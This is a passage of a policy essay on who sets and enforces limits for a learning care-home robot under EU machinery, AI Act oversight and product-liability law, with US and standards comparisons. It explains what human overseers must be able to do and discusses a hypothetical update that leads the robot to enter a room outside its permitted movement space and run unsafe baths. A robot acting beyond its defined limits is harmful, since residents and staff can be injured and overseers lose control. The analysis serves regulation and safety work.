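People may also disagree even when they have all the facts. Suppose 30 of the home's 40 residents are happy for the robot to record so that it can learn, and 10 are not. Each resident should decide for her own room, because the majority shouldn't be able to allow cameras into the others' bedrooms. The home could limit recording in the lounge to between two and four in the afternoon, and keep another sitting room free of cameras during those hours.

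Lifting is harder to settle. A carer with a bad back may want the robot to lift a resident who wants only people to touch her. The resident has a strong claim to decide who handles her body, but her choice could injure the carer. Two carers with a hoist might satisfy both. If the home doesn't have enough staff for that, the manager will have to decide between them and explain the decision to both.

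## Who sets the limits in law, and who pays when they fail?

The care home's manager sets only some of the robot's limits. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to set others before it sells the robot. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible, and a new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a robot injures someone. As of early December 2026, most of the rules that matter for robots have not yet taken effect, and the EU changed part of the timetable in July.

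| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The new liability rules, for products that reach the market from that day |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's oversight rules for a list of high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Matching oversight rules for machinery, at the latest |

### Staying inside a defined task

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It sets special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data on how its safety software makes decisions and keep the data for a year. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

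The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, thinks the term covers more than many technologists would assume. A robot that adds each day's experience to a memory bank is plainly self-evolving. But if a robot's policy changes only in quarterly updates, its manufacturer might argue that the robot isn't self-evolving because engineers make the changes.

In both cases, the manufacturer must also fix the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. So the care-home robot may learn to take a quicker route to the bedrooms, but not to keep a shorter stopping distance.

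### The same robot after an update

Suppose an update in March 2027 makes the robot cut through the laundry room to save time and run hotter baths for residents who ask for a "toasty" one.

If the manufacturer didn't include the laundry room in the movement space, the shortcut breaks the rule. The hot bath doesn't, because running baths is one of the robot's tasks, even though it did the task badly. A broader requirement, that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, seems to cover the bath. However, no manufacturer can guarantee this for a learned policy. Under the Regulation, if an objective can't be met given the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. It must also try to eliminate a hazard or guard against it before relying on a warning, so it should fit a valve that limits the water temperature, not just print a caution in the manual.

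The duty to keep records applies only to software that performs a safety function, such as a monitor that brakes the machine when someone comes near. It may not cover the learned policy's choice of 41°C, and a mechanical valve records nothing. The recorded data serve only to show an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. The Regulation gives the home and the resident no right to see them.

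A separate log must record interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. It would help an inspector establish which version was running on the day of an accident, but it might not show what a memory bank had added since that version was uploaded.

The manufacturer could meet the duty to allow correction by letting people restore the previous version. The Regulation doesn't specify who must restore it or how quickly, so the home should settle both in its contract.

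The March update may not require a new assessment. A "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Hotter baths might require neither. But the manufacturer's original risk assessment does have to consider any hazards it can foresee from the way it intends the machine to evolve, including those from retraining if it plans to retrain the robot every quarter.

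### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act's rule on human oversight, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, doesn't require a person to approve each action. It requires designers to make effective oversight possible, in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
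- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

The second item is weak protection, since programmers who checked an AI agent's work missed most of the defects despite a written warning. The Machinery Regulation takes better account of the limits of people's attention, because it directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A manufacturer that relied on a carer watching the corridor all day would be unlikely to comply.

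Article 14 no longer applies directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them out of most of the AI Act in July. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Under the original timetable, all of the AI Act's rules would have applied by August 2027.

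In the meantime, the machinery rules provide for some supervision. According to CEMA, which represents farm machinery makers, an autonomous mobile machine must send alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

The new oversight rules may not cover the care-home robot, even in 2028. They will apply to high-risk AI systems, and a system built into a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Under the Digital Omnibus, software intended only for convenience or automation has no safety function, although a component is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The Machinery Regulation's strictest list includes machine learning that performs safety functions. A manufacturer that uses a simple, non-learning monitor for safety could therefore argue that its robot isn't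 high-risk.

That would be reasonable for collisions, which the monitor can prevent. But it can't determine who may drink, and a nurse's oversight matters most for that kind of decision.

The provisions that the Commission must carry over also concern manufacturers, and cover design, quality management, records, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. They leave out a separate duty in the AI Act, which requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The manufacturer might therefore have to build a good approval screen, while the machinery rules would not require the home to give a carer time to read it. National governments could fill this gap, since the Machinery Regulation lets them make their own rules to protect people while a machine is in use, as long as these don't require changes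 to the machine that conflict with the Regulation.

Software that draws up the carers' rota probably falls under the AI Act's list of high-risk uses if it assigns work according to how individual carers behave. Article 14 would then apply to it directly from December 2027.

### Who pays for a scald?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An official correction in May 2026 settled that date. If the manufacturer put the home's robot on the market in November 2026, the 1985 directive still applies.

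A scalded resident has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the needs of the people the product is meant for and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A robot sold to care homes should therefore be safe for people who can't feel that the water is too hot.

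Software counts as a product too, so the company that wrote the policy may be liable alongside the company that built the robot. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates has that control.

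The manufacturer would therefore be liable for the hotter baths after the March update. It would probably also be liable for what the robot learned by itself in the home, because the manufacturer could have corrected that change in the software. If the home substantially modified the robot without the manufacturer's consent and put it back into service, the home might count as the manufacturer.

Few residents could prove a defect in a learned policy on their own, so the Product Liability Directive helps them. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it doesn't, the court presumes the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A laundry worker whom the robot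 hit outside its movement space could use the presumption about safety rules. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The resident who couldn't swallow and fell ill after the robot brought her water would have a harder case. If the home hadn't followed the manual's instruction to connect the robot to its nursing notes, a court might find nothing wrong with the robot, and her family would then have to sue the home for negligence under national law. Her claim against the manufacturer would be much stronger if it had sold the robot for medication rounds without any way to read such orders.

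The directive also gives some protection against the moral crumple zone. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the resident full compensation, even if the mistake was a carer tapping "yes" on the approval screen. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from others.

One defence recalls the old worry about machines whose behaviour nobody could foresee. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the robot was under the manufacturer's control. This test is demanding because the manufacturer's own ignorance isn't enough. An earlier, similar scald in another home would make the defence much harder to use. Countries may also exclude the defence, at least for some kinds of product, so whether a family wins compensation might depend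 on where they live.

But the records may not last long enough. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The Machinery Regulation requires the robot's safety data to be kept for only one year. If her family learned of the defect 18 months after the scald, the manufacturer might lawfully have deleted the data, and a court could hardly penalise it for not disclosing evidence it no longer had.

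### Permits and workplace duties in the United States

California sets legal limits on driverless cars through permits, so it could bar Waymo's cars from freeways while allowing them on other roads. A regulator can change these limits as evidence comes in.

The EU relies more on assessment before sale. Its authorities can still order a manufacturer to make a risky machine safe, withdraw it or recall it, even if the machine meets every requirement. But nobody has to review the robot's record before it takes on a new chore. A permit system would require that review, though it suits a few large fleets better than thousands of care homes. A regulator could make permits manageable for care homes by licensing each model for particular chores, based on records from all the homes that use it.

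American workplace law gives employers a general duty to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This protects the carer whom a robot might crush against a wall, but not the resident, who isn't an employee. She would mostly have to sue. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi company that paid a multi-million-dollar settlement after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The car had misread the situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still.

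### Standards for robots that share space or walk

Laws like the Machinery Regulation state what a manufacturer must achieve, and technical standards describe how. If the EU has officially recognised a standard, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. Without such a standard, the manufacturer has to show for itself that it complies.

The main industrial standard, ISO 10218, excludes care homes. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is a closer fit because it covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. But it predates vision-language-action models, so it wasn't written for robots whose behaviour changes with each round of training. In 2025, an ISO committee was drafting a first standard for walking robots, ISO 25785-1. It concerns industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, so it wouldn't settle what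 a humanoid should do beside a frail resident.

The Machinery Regulation's rule on stopping is also hard to apply to walking robots. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to the motors concerned, which could make a two-legged robot fall over. The Regulation allows a stop with the power on if operation requires it and the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. The manufacturer of a humanoid would presumably rely on this exception, but it would have to show that the robot could keep its balance for as long as anyone was near.

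Standards for AI are late as well. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. It may help a company organise its checks, but it doesn't specify how often a robot may misjudge a bath.

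### Manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers complain that they must meet legal requirements before anyone has explained how. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (January 2026) asked the Commission to postpone the rules on protecting software from tampering and on logging interventions and software versions. It said the relevant standards were expected only in late 2026. It also warned that manufacturers would have to comply twice, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act brings in related requirements in December 2027, and that smaller firms would suffer most.

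Under the July amendment, both rules still apply from January 2027. The rules are defensible because manufacturers have known the text since 2023, and without the log nobody may be able to tell which safety software was running when a resident was hurt. But the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because standards were missing, so manufacturers can fairly ask why missing standards didn't justify a delay here too. Official guidance on what an adequate log contains would help small firms more than a delay would help residents.

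Manufacturers had more success with their complaint about overlapping laws. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) also found that the AI Act and the machinery rules together created "confusing and tangled requirements". Moving machinery out of most of the AI Act should reduce the confusion. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU presented this change at short notice, and it remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but the result depends on what the Commission writes. If the Commission merely copies Article 14, residents will gain little beyond a stop button and a warning about over-reliance.

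### Does a defined task suit a robot that can do anything?

A general-purpose robot is useful because its owner can give it chores its manufacturer never listed. The Machinery Regulation requires a defined task but doesn't specify how narrow the definition must be. A manufacturer could define the task as "carries meals from the kitchen to the bedrooms", which an inspector can check, or as "helps with everyday care", which excludes almost nothing.

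The narrow definition is safer, but extending it takes a lot of testing. Suppose a manufacturer wants to cover 20 chores in five kinds of room with four kinds of resident, or 400 combinations. To be 95% confident that the error rate in each is below about 1%, it would need roughly 300 faultless trials of each, or 120,000 in all. One robot doing 200 tasks a day would take 600 days, and a retrained policy would need new evidence. Perlo and colleagues argue more generally that high autonomy and continuous learning challenge existing safety-testing methods. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, with industry standards to provide some clarity until legislation, which takes longer, is in place.

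Manufacturers can test some combinations less than others, because stacking towels is much the same in any room. They could define a broad task space for chores whose errors people can easily fix, and a narrow one for baths, drinks and lifting. The robot could then fetch a resident's slippers even if nobody had listed slippers, but becoming good at carrying glasses wouldn't allow it to start giving her drinks. The robot would keep most of its usefulness, and manufacturers would focus the expensive tests on the chores that can injure people.

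Another gap in the Regulation affects general-purpose robots. It excludes many appliances intended for domestic use, so the maker of a robot sold for private kitchens might argue that the Regulation doesn't cover it. The same robot could then have a legally defined task in a care home but not in a private home.

### Compensation without an explanation

These laws make it more likely that an injured resident gets paid, but they only partly close the responsibility gap. Under the Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer has to pay whether or not anyone is to blame. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the resident can claim from the importer or another company in the supply chain. Her family has to rely on national law to establish blame. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) discusses the Commission's withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was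 meant to make fault-based claims easier. A claim that the home was negligent therefore still depends heavily on the country.

The family may also get money without learning what happened. The duty to disclose evidence applies only in court, where judges can keep trade secrets confidential, and a manufacturer can avoid a judgment by settling.

The directive provides compensation only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. If the robot unlawfully kept a resident indoors for an evening, she would have to rely on other laws. If it threw away her newspaper cuttings, she could claim their value as property, which might be a few cents, but she could claim for her distress only if national law allowed it.

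The law is clearest about who must prevent harm before the sale, because the manufacturer has to carry out the risk assessment. It is much less clear about who in the home must know which records the robot reads. The home can settle this in the contract when it buys the robot. The contract could name a nurse who may suspend any of the robot's tasks, and oblige the manufacturer to tell the nurse what each update changes. It could also require the manufacturer to keep the records of any injury for at least ten years, since claims under the directive normally expire after that time. Finally, it could promise the family a meeting with the nurse and the manufacturer within two weeks of an accident, whether or not anyone sues.
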